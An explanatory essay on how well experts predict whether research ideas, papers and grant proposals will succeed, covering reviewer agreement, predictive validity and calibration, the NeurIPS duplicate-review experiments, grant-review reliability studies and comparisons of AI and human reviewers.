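# How reliably can experts judge whether an unpublished research idea will work?

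## What it means to judge an idea, and how the judgment is scored

Researchers, funders and laboratories judge research ideas before anyone has tried them. A doctoral student chooses one project out of several, a funding agency ranks hundreds of proposals, and an AI company decides which experiments get computing time and sometimes which ideas to keep confidential. An idea here is a description of a proposed method or study, written before any results exist. It works if it does what its author intended when someone carries it out, as judged by a stated measure such as whether it scores higher than an existing method.

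Suppose a reviewer reads a two-page description of an untested way to train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and must predict whether it will beat a standard training method. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' scores for untried ideas with the scores the same ideas received after execution, meaning after a researcher had built the method, run the experiments and written up the results. One reviewer wrote of an untried method for reducing social bias in a model's answers, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that if the method failed there might be no paper at all, but the review form still required a score. After execution, the project's overall score averaged 4.0 out of 10, which on that form means rejection at a major AI conference.

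We can measure how good the reviewer's number was in several ways. Agreement is how closely a second reviewer, working alone, would match the first one's verdict. Predictive validity is how closely verdicts track what later happens. Calibration is how closely reviewers' confidence matches how often they are right. A reviewer can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

### From idea to published finding

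Research usually passes through four stages at which someone may judge it, and the judge has more information at each one. It begins as an idea, described in a page or a few pages. A full proposal adds a detailed plan, a budget, often some early data, and the applicants' record. A finished paper contains results. A published finding has also satisfied reviewers and editors.

Most of the evidence concerns the later stages because journals, conferences and funders routinely produce many reviews, whereas checking a judgment about a bare idea requires somebody to do the research. The 43 researchers who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues spent an average of 103 hours each.

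Reviewers seem to agree less when they have less to read. In an earlier experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts review short proposals for experiments on language models. The human-written proposals averaged about 900 words, and reviewers spent about 32 minutes on each review. The team randomly split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked how often the other half put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024, two large machine-learning conferences. The comparison is rough, because the conferences had their own reviewers and forms, and each bare idea had only two to four reviewers to split. Still,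 it is a reason to expect that figures from finished papers overstate how reliably experts judge ideas.

### What the judge is predicting

"Good idea" can mean that the idea will work, that it is novel, that other researchers will cite it, or that its result will replicate, meaning that repeating the study with new data will give the same result.

Whether an idea works is the easiest of these to define, provided someone chooses the measure first. The review form of Si and colleagues has a ten-point scale for effectiveness against baselines, the existing methods used for comparison. A 3 means roughly on par with them, a 5 means mixed results, and an 8 means strong and consistent improvement. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, instead used pairs of ideas for the same goal and asked the judge which would perform better. The winner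 is the idea that does better on more benchmarks, the field's standard tests. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar definition to 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards. These definitions are narrow, since a method can win on most benchmarks and still cost too much to run.

Novelty has no such test, and rating an idea as novel is different from predicting that it will work. Among the reviewers of bare ideas in the 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between novelty scores and expected effectiveness. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The reviewers' overall scores correlated most strongly with excitement (0.85), followed by novelty (0.73) and expected effectiveness (0.64), and barely at all with feasibility (0.10). An overall score is therefore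 only partly a forecast of whether an idea will work.

Citations are a popular outcome measure because they are easy to count. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that grant review has no accepted gold standard of quality, and that critics fault citation counts for not tracking novelty, rigour and potential. This objection makes null results hard to interpret. For example, *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports no association between reviewers' recommendations and later citations at one German medical journal. The reviewers may have been unable to tell good papers from bad, or citations may measure something they were right to ignore.

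### One hundred ideas, twenty of which work

If 20 of the 100 ideas in a pool would work, the base rate (the share of ideas that work) is 20%. Plain accuracy is a poor score for such a pool. A judge who rejects all 100 ideas is right about the 80 that fail, and is therefore 80% accurate without finding a single good idea. A judge who picks 20 ideas, 10 of which work, finds half of the good ideas but is also 80% accurate, having wrongly accepted 10 and wrongly rejected 10.

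Predictive validity distinguishes these judges. It is usually a correlation between verdict and outcome, which is 0.375 for the judge who found ten good ideas. The correlation is undefined for the judge who rejects everything, because that verdict never varies.

Any score also needs to be compared with what guessing would get. Someone who picks 20 of the 100 ideas at random will, on average, pick 4 that work and judge 68 of the 100 correctly. Someone who guesses which of two ideas is better will be right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 60% is therefore better than guessing for pairs but worse than guessing for the pool of 100.

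Now let two judges each pick 20 ideas, with 8 ideas on both lists. They agree about those 8 and about the 68 that neither picked, which makes 76 out of 100. That sounds high, but two people choosing by lot would agree on 68 (0.2 × 0.2 for a shared yes plus 0.8 × 0.8 for a shared no). Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement for yes-or-no verdicts, removes the part due to chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

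The judges have covered a quarter of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

Two judges can agree perfectly and still predict outcomes poorly. Suppose both pick the same 20 of 100 ideas, so their kappa is 1, but all 20 fail and 20 of the ideas they turned down work. Each judge is then right about 60 ideas, fewer than they would average by picking 20 at random, and the correlation between their verdicts and the outcomes is −0.25.

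Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs of ideas to specialists in language processing, with five experts judging each pair. Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right on only 48.9% of the pairs, which is about chance. The experts agreed less than the 75.1% suggests, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time.

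Review forms mostly ask for a score instead of a yes or no, and for scores the common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, treat each score as an underlying quality plus the reviewer's error, which gives:

intraclass correlation = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality has a variance of 1 across the pool of ideas and error has a variance of 3, the intraclass correlation is 0.25, so a quarter of the variance in scores comes from differences between the ideas and the rest depends on who read them. The variance attributed to quality would also include the effect of any prejudice that every reviewer holds.

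*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. The two measures can give different values even for the same reviewers. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports a kappa of 0.11 and an intraclass correlation of 0.17 for 2,264 manuscripts at one American journal. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that whether reviewers at a German journal were judged to agree well or poorly depended on the version of kappa used.

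Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the results. If a judge gives ten ideas a 70% chance each and seven of them work, the judge is well calibrated at that level. If 20 of the 100 ideas in the pool work, a judge who says "20%" about every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose among them. Calibration is still useful, because a calibrated judge's confident verdicts deserve more trust than the hesitant ones. *SciPredict* (2026) tested forecasts of natural-science experiments and found that experts were right about 20% of the time but well calibrated. The language models in the same test were right 14% to 26% of the time, and their confidence was a poor guide to which forecasts were correct.

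The last term, range restriction, describes a fault in the data that shrinks correlations when outcomes are visible only for items someone has already selected. Suppose scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5 across all proposals, and a funder supports only the top-scoring fifth. Among the funded proposals, the correlation drops to about 0.26, though the reviewers are no worse. Range restriction also lowers measured agreement between reviewers. In one mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded, the intraclass correlation was zero, and other writers took this as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues examined 2,076 applications to the same agency across the full range of quality and found an intraclass correlation of 0.34 for a single reviewer.

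### How disagreement limits accuracy

Low agreement among judges limits how accurate they can be, though agreement doesn't establish that they are accurate. This follows from classical test theory, which Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017) set out for medical questionnaires in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*. In this theory, a judge's score is X = T + E, where T is the average score the idea would get over many independent repetitions of the judging, and E is the error on this occasion. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. It equals the squared correlation between X and T, and researchers can estimate it by correlating two interchangeable judgments of the same items.

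Random error cannot foretell an outcome Y, so whatever predictive power the score has must come through T:

correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability

The first factor on the right cannot exceed 1, so predictive validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. If reliability is 0.25, predictive validity can be at most 0.5.

The two judges whose lists of 20 shared 8 ideas had a kappa of 0.25. If we use that as the reliability, neither judge can be expected to exceed a validity of 0.5, or 12 working ideas among the 20 picked. A judge at this ceiling would accept each of the 20 working ideas with probability 0.6 and each of the 80 failing ideas with probability 0.1, for an average of 12 + 8 = 20 picks. Two such judges would share 8 picks on average (20 × 0.36 + 80 × 0.01).

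Noise in the outcome lowers the ceiling further. *A standard for test reliability in group research* restates Spearman's attenuation formula, which sets the ceiling at the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the experiment that tests the idea has a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Averaging several judges' scores makes the judgment more reliable and raises the ceiling.

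The limit rests on the assumptions that judges are interchangeable and that their errors are random, unrelated to the outcome and independent between judges. Panels of experts meet these assumptions only roughly. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, note that reviewers of grant proposals often disagree systematically, because they weigh originality, feasibility and track record differently. In that case an individual can exceed the limit. If half the reviewers in a pool are always right and half score at random, two reviewers drawn from it will correlate at 0.25 on average. The average validity of a reviewer will be 0.5, equal to the limit, even though half the pool is perfect. The limit applies to a typical member of the pool, and low agreement alone cannot rule out that some members are much better.

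If every judge is drawn to ideas with impressive mathematics, this shared error raises reliability and the ceiling it sets on validity, while validity itself stays the same or falls. High reliability therefore doesn't mean that validity is close to that ceiling. Smits and colleagues give the example of a depression questionnaire with a reliability of 0.93, which would allow a validity of up to 0.96, but its correlation with a clinical diagnosis was 0.40.

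Even when scores are perfectly valid, unreliability alone leads to many wrong selections. Bartoš and Martinková modeled this using National Institutes of Health data, in which each application had about three reviewers and the agency funded 18%. In their model, about 40% of the selected applications would fall outside the true top 18%. The actual share is probably higher, because real scores are not perfectly valid.

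### Kinds of evidence

| Source of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of reviewers judge the same finished papers | Agreement | Whether either set is right |
| Researchers compare grant scores with later output | Predictive validity among funded proposals | How the rejected proposals would have done; whether citations measure quality |
| Forecasters predict which published findings will replicate | Accuracy and calibration against a clear outcome | Skill with untried ideas, since a result already exists |
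| Forecasters predict the results of new experiments | Accuracy and calibration before any result exists | Skill at choosing which experiments to run |
| Judges pick the better idea of a pair drawn from published papers | Accuracy against a 50% chance level | Performance on an unfiltered pool, where most ideas may fail |
| Judges rate ideas, and researchers then carry them out | Predictive validity for untried ideas | Precise estimates, since samples are small; how far the executor's skill decided the result |

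## Finished papers reviewed twice

The NeurIPS conference has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their finished work at conferences, so each committee read complete papers, including the results. The two experiments directly measure how much the decision on a paper depends on who reviews it.

### The 2014 experiment

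Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's program chairs. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers at random into two committees. They assigned the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both committees covered the same range of expertise. Each committee put all the selected papers through the full review process, normally with at least three reviewers per paper, and each paper's authors replied to the two committees separately. The conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted to accept. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

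| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44, about 26% each. If both had drawn lots at those rates, they would have disagreed about 38.7% of the papers:

(43/166 × 122/166) + (123/166 × 44/166) = 0.387

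Observed agreement was therefore 0.741 and chance agreement 0.613, which gives:

κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

The raw agreement of 74% is close to the 75% among the specialists who judged pairs of ideas for Wen and colleagues, but chance alone would produce 61% agreement here and 69% in their study.

Most public discussion focused on the accepted papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so rerunning the conference would have replaced about half of its program. This figure is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again anywhere from 38% to the low 60s. The result surprised many researchers, although the median guess on a forecasting site the week before was that the committees would disagree on about 30% of papers.

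### The 2021 repetition

By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers believed reviewing had become noisier. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers, this time without telling the committees. Both committees accepted 99 papers, only one accepted 203, and neither accepted the other 580. They therefore disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with 35.1% expected if acceptances had been random, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.34. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other turned down 50.6%. On these measures, reviewing was about as consistent as in 2014.

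The 580 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. These count as agreement, although neither committee reached a decision on them. Without them, disagreement rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, which may also have distorted the result.

Some of the disagreement was mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one they would not mind seeing changed. If these near misses count as agreement, the committees disagreed on only 16.0% of the papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. The area chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45% and conceded that the other committee was right in 7%. But on 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and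 reached opposite decisions.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the conference accepted fewer papers. Committees recommend a few of the papers they accept for a talk or a featured slot. If the conference had accepted only those, about 3% of the total, one committee would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common. On average, each committee would have turned down 88.8% of the other's choices, only an 8% improvement on drawing lots. At the actual acceptance rate, the improvement was 35%. Area chairs choose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience, which may be an especially subjective judgment, but the improvement also fell, to 25%, when only the weakest accepted papers were dropped, for an acceptance rate of 16%. Accepting more papers left it at 35%. Reviewers seem somewhat able to separate better papers from worse ones, but much less able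 to agree on the few best.

The two committees agreed just as poorly about which papers raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with 3 in common, which gives a kappa of about 0.11.

### How much of a score is personal opinion

To find the source of the inconsistency, Cortes and Lawrence modeled about 6,000 review scores from 2014. They treated each score as the sum of the quality that all of a paper's reviewers see in it, the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. These parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, they found that personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variance (1.27 out of 2.55).

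Personal opinion probably accounts for more than half of the variance in scores. Cortes and Lawrence take the other half, 0.50, as a match for the correlation of 0.55 that they observed between the two committees' scores. But the 0.55 is a correlation between averages of about three reviews, and averaging cancels some of the personal opinion. If single reviews correlated at 0.50, averages of three should correlate at 0.75. Working backwards from 0.55 gives about 0.29 for single reviews, close to the mean of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals. Personal opinion would then make up about 70% of the variance. The gap between 0.50 and 0.29 may exist because reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and adjust their scores, and the resulting agreement is counted as quality in the model. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out this bias in a similar model of ICLR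 conference scores.

Even so, averaging makes a committee's score fairly reliable. If we treat the correlation of 0.55 as that reliability, the score's predictive validity could be as high as 0.74.

### Scores and later citations

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the reviewers' scores predicted how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680 online, many in other leading venues. Among those 680, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

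The accepted papers are only the top quarter by verdict, and correlations tend to be lower within a narrow range of scores, which weakens that conclusion. Suppose scores and citations follow bell curves, correlate at 0.29 across all submissions, and the conference accepts every paper above a fixed score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among the rejected papers, which matches the observed value, and about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, two standard errors below 0.15. This is some evidence that reviewers are worse at telling good papers apart than at spotting weak ones, but it is much weaker than it seems from comparing 0.05 with 0.22 directly.

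Cortes and Lawrence could not trace nearly half of the rejected papers, and the ones they did trace appeared in venues of differing prestige. If the higher-scoring papers ended up in better-known venues, they may have been cited more because more people read those venues.

Citations may also be the wrong test. As Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge, citation counts miss uses of research in industry and public policy, and the main score was never meant to predict impact. The 2014 form had a separate yes-or-no question about whether a paper might have a major impact, and the answers correlated with citations at 0.16 among accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor on the form, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

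### Authors judging their own papers

In 2021 the NeurIPS organizers asked authors to estimate the chance that each of their submissions would be accepted, and to rank their submissions by scientific contribution. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports 9,907 estimates, from about 27% of those eligible.

The authors were badly calibrated about their own papers' chances of acceptance. The survey included the conference's acceptance rate in recent years, about 21%, yet their median estimate was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8%. Estimates up to 35% tracked the real acceptance rate well, but above that, papers with higher estimates were not more likely to be accepted.

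Their rankings were more informative. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second committee would do about as well. The 2021 results imply that, given one paper the first committee accepted and one it rejected, a second committee would reverse both decisions 8% of the time, repeat both 42% of the time and give the two papers the same verdict 50% of the time. If it broke those ties by coin toss, it would disagree with the first committee on 33% of such pairs. The comparison is rough, because papers by the same author may be closer in quality than papers in general.

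Co-authors contradicted each other almost as often, on 32% of the pairs of joint papers that both had ranked. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to rank papers objectively. Another explanation is that papers do differ in quality, but each author sees only part of the difference and judges it with a lot of error. Work at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, gives some support to this second explanation. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), adjusting the 2023 review scores to fit authors' rankings of their own papers gave better estimates of the scores those papers could expect.

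### What gatekeepers turned away

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. But the journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, so choosing at random would have rejected all 14 about 40% of the time. On average, the manuscripts that editors rejected without review later collected fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers.

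Machine learning conferences have also rejected papers that later became influential. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's paper on distillation, now a standard way to train a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR rejected the paper introducing RoBERTa, a widely used language model, in 2020, and the paper introducing Mamba, an influential alternative to the design behind most chatbots, in 2024. People find these cases by checking whether famous papers were ever rejected, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often reviewers make this mistake. Cortes and Lawrence used a fairer method, tracing a whole year's rejections, and found that the most cited paper NeurIPS rejected in 2014 had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

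*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts a classic psychology experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted published articles to the journals that had printed them, with invented author names and institutions. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine of the articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The second reviewers may have been reacting to the loss of prestige as well as disagreeing with the first reviewers.

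### Newer estimates

As of October 2026, Huang counts the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of how a conference's decisions would change if a second committee reviewed the same papers. Researchers have since tried to estimate this from public scores. Huang simulated pairs of committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over those years.

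Those scores are from after reviewers had seen the authors' replies and discussed the papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) models the scores that reviewers gave before that stage. In its model, which accepts the top 32% of papers, 56% of accepted papers would have been accepted again in a rerun in 2023, and 47% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out in late 2026. Most of the drop in the last year came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

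Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but that may not improve their decisions. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 between the first scores and the last. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without giving reviewers any new information about the papers. The correlation still rose, to 0.26, while the share of accepted papers that many independent reviewers would have placed in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, which the simulation leaves out. Still, the NeurIPS 2021 data also suggest that discussion may not improve decisions. Discussion within each of the two committees barely increased agreement between them, with the correlation between their average scores rising only from 0.575 to 0.586.

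AI reviewers can agree with one another without being accurate. In tests modeled on the NeurIPS experiments, *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models were more consistent than human committees. But *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared panels of models with human reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions and found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. Mueller measured accuracy against human judgment, so the result doesn't show whether either group was right about the papers.

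### Better reviews and better forecasts

Language models can nevertheless write reviews that people prefer to human ones. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, a Harvard working paper, King and Worthington (2026) took 124 draft papers and 134 reviews from a service that pays outside experts for detailed feedback. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts, then had GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compare the reviews without knowing which were which. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time, and that three former journal editors, who compared ten pairs each, chose it in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

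Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, so one is a poor judge of another, and that editors who had not read the papers closely could not assess a review's scientific depth. Studies that asked authors instead have had mixed results. Li cites one by Lemberger and colleagues, in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness, and one by Biswas and colleagues, in which authors preferred AI reviews in more categories but listed weak big-picture judgment among the AI reviews' main faults.

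Even if the AI reviews are better, they may not be better predictions. The service tells its reviewers to help the author revise, and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. Neither the experts nor the AI had to make a forecast that later events could confirm. The lower error rate is for claims about the manuscript, which someone can check by reading it. A reviewer who makes ten fair criticisms of a paper may be no better at predicting whether its main result will hold up than one who writes two vague sentences of praise. To compare the experts and the AI as forecasters, we would need both to state, for example, the probability that the result will replicate, and someone would then have to repeat the study.

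### From papers to ideas

Reviewers of a finished paper seldom have to predict whether a method will work, because the results are in front of them. They can still misread the evidence. In some of the split decisions of 2021, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. Reviewers also have to decide whether the work is new and important enough, and they can disagree about that even when they accept all the results. Someone judging an untried idea has to make the same decision and also guess the results. We should therefore expect less agreement about ideas, which fits Si and colleagues' rough comparison of bare ideas with NeurIPS papers.

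Conclusions about accuracy are harder to carry over from papers to ideas. Experts who disagree about papers might still predict experiments fairly well, because whether a method beats a baseline has a definite answer, while whether a paper deserves a place at a conference may not. The papers that reach a committee also come disproportionately from ideas that worked at least in part, because researchers often abandon failed projects without writing them up. Even a committee that ranked those papers perfectly might have been unable to pick out the failures before anyone ran the experiments.

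## Research proposals: agreement among reviewers and later results

Grant reviewers judge research earlier than conference committees do, before the main results exist. Researchers have studied agreement among grant reviewers for more than forty years. They know much less about how accurate the reviewers' judgments are, because funders usually learn how a project turns out only if they pay for it.

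### New reviewers for old proposals

In 1981 Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published an experiment on 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation. They took 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics) and sent them to new reviewers, about four per proposal. Harnad's *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (1985) recounts the results and disputes how Cole and colleagues presented them.

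The new reviewers' average scores correlated with the original averages at 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field. Cole and colleagues then ranked the proposals by each set of scores. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, whereas chance alone would have put half of them there. Cole and colleagues counted each of these as a reversed funding decision, and concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and the applicant and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

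Harnad objected that counting reversals only restates the correlation in a more dramatic form. The arithmetic supports this, since two sets of scores that follow bell curves and correlate at 0.63 will put about 28% of proposals on opposite sides of the midpoint. Harnad also pointed out that the foundation's program officers read the reviewers' comments as well as the scores, so a changed ranking would not always have changed the decision. A correlation of 0.63 between averages of about four reviews implies a correlation of about 0.3 between single reviews, close to that among NeurIPS reviewers in 2014.

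Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, used simulation to study 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. They repeatedly redrew each proposal's scores at random from those its panel members had given, and recorded how often it would have won funding. They found that 9% of the proposals always won, 61% never did, and 29% won in some draws and lost in others. Of the 620 proposals the council had actually funded, 59% lost in some draws, though this figure includes proposals that lost only rarely. The panels evidently rejected most proposals consistently but were much less consistent about which ones to fund.

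The worst result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which found zero agreement among reviewers in a mock review of 25 cancer research proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A proposal's score depended more on who reviewed it than on the research it described. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers were consistent in how they turned a proposal's weaknesses into a score, but they differed in how much each weakness affected the score.

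### Whether the proposals were too similar

All 25 of those proposals eventually won funding from an agency that funds about 18% of applications, so their range of quality may have been too narrow to show much agreement. Erosheva and colleagues tested this explanation by ranking their 2,076 NIH applications by average score and dropping the weakest. When they kept less than about 69% of the applications, the estimated reliability of a single reviewer fell from 0.34 to exactly zero.

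This test probably exaggerates the problem. Erosheva and colleagues selected applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, so removing applications with low averages also removed many of the scores that were low by chance. The 2018 experiment used new reviewers, whose errors were independent of the original decisions. If quality and errors follow bell curves, and three reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.34, together pick the top 18% of applications, new reviewers scoring those applications should have a reliability of about 0.21. The 2018 estimate was zero, with a 95% confidence interval that reached only 0.14. Nine of the 25 proposals were also early versions that the agency had turned down, which should have widened the range of quality. The similarity of the proposals therefore explains much of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it unless good proposals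 are closer in quality than a bell curve implies.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a somewhat wider range of proposals. Of their 48 NIH proposals, half had won funding at the first attempt, and half were the original versions of proposals that won only after revision. The set included no projects that NIH never funded. Each proposal went to about 26 of the 412 reviewers. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

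In the largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They found that agreement was low for single reviewers and moderate for averages of reviewers' scores.

| Proposals | Which proposals | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,690 in Norway (Hesselberg and colleagues) | Full range | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (about 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers) |
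| 2,076 at the NIH (Erosheva and colleagues) | Full range | 0.34 | 0.61 (three reviewers) |
| 72 at the American Institute of Biological Sciences (Erosheva and colleagues) | Full range | 0.37 | 0.64 (three reviewers) |
| 48 at the NIH (Forscher and colleagues) | Eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 (three reviewers) |
| 25 at the NIH (Pier and colleagues, 2018) | Eventually funded | 0 | 0 |

The full-range studies are more informative about how reviewers judge all the proposals a funder receives. Average reviewer scores with a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65 could in principle predict outcomes with a validity of 0.71 to 0.81. When money is short, however, the most important decision is which good applications to fund, and the studies of funded proposals are more informative about how reviewers make that choice.

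*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assess applications to a large European Union research fellowship program. This seems to contradict the findings above, but most of those applications were strong and received high scores. Two reviewers who give nearly every proposal between 80 and 95 points will rarely be far apart, even if they rank the proposals quite differently.

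### The applicant and the idea

Reviewers agree most about the person applying. In the experiment by Forscher and colleagues, the rating of the investigator was the most reliable, at about 0.3 for the average of three reviewers. Ratings of the proposal's significance would need at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may simply count an applicant's publications and past grants. Different reviewers can get similar counts whether or not the counts predict anything.

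A field experiment in the Netherlands suggests that the full proposal may have little effect on how panelists rank applicants. In *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024) worked with the Dutch Research Council on a competition for early-career awards of 800,000 euros. A random half of the panelists received each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half received the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The two groups' rankings did not detectably differ. The panelists may have been mostly judging CVs, or one paragraph may be enough to convey what matters about an idea. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it could have missed a small effect. If the panelists were mostly judging CVs, the reliability of grant scores overstates how well reviewers agree about ideas.

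Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to help reviewers agree. Hesselberg and colleagues expected experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject to disagree less than general panel members, but expert reviews showed about 15% more disagreement than average. Funders don't assign experts at random and may send them the applications that are hardest to judge, which could explain the higher disagreement. Reviewers assigned to assess an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from particular reviewers who consistently disagreed with the others, so replacing those reviewers would not solve the problem.

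### What discussion does

Many funders bring reviewers together to discuss their scores. For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues set up four panels of 8 to 12 experienced NIH reviewers and had them assess a shared pool of 25 proposals. Three reviewers scored each proposal in advance. Each panel discussed the better-scoring half, and then every member gave a final score.

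Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After discussion, agreement within panels rose from 0.09 to 0.67, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

Videos of the meetings show how this can happen when each panel works out its own idea of what the scores mean. Before the meetings, the reviewers assigned to one proposal in two of the panels had given it the same average score, 3.0 on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. In one panel, all three reviewers were about to settle on a 4 when the chair said this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems. All three changed their scores to 5. That panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 to 90, while the other panel gave the proposal a 30.

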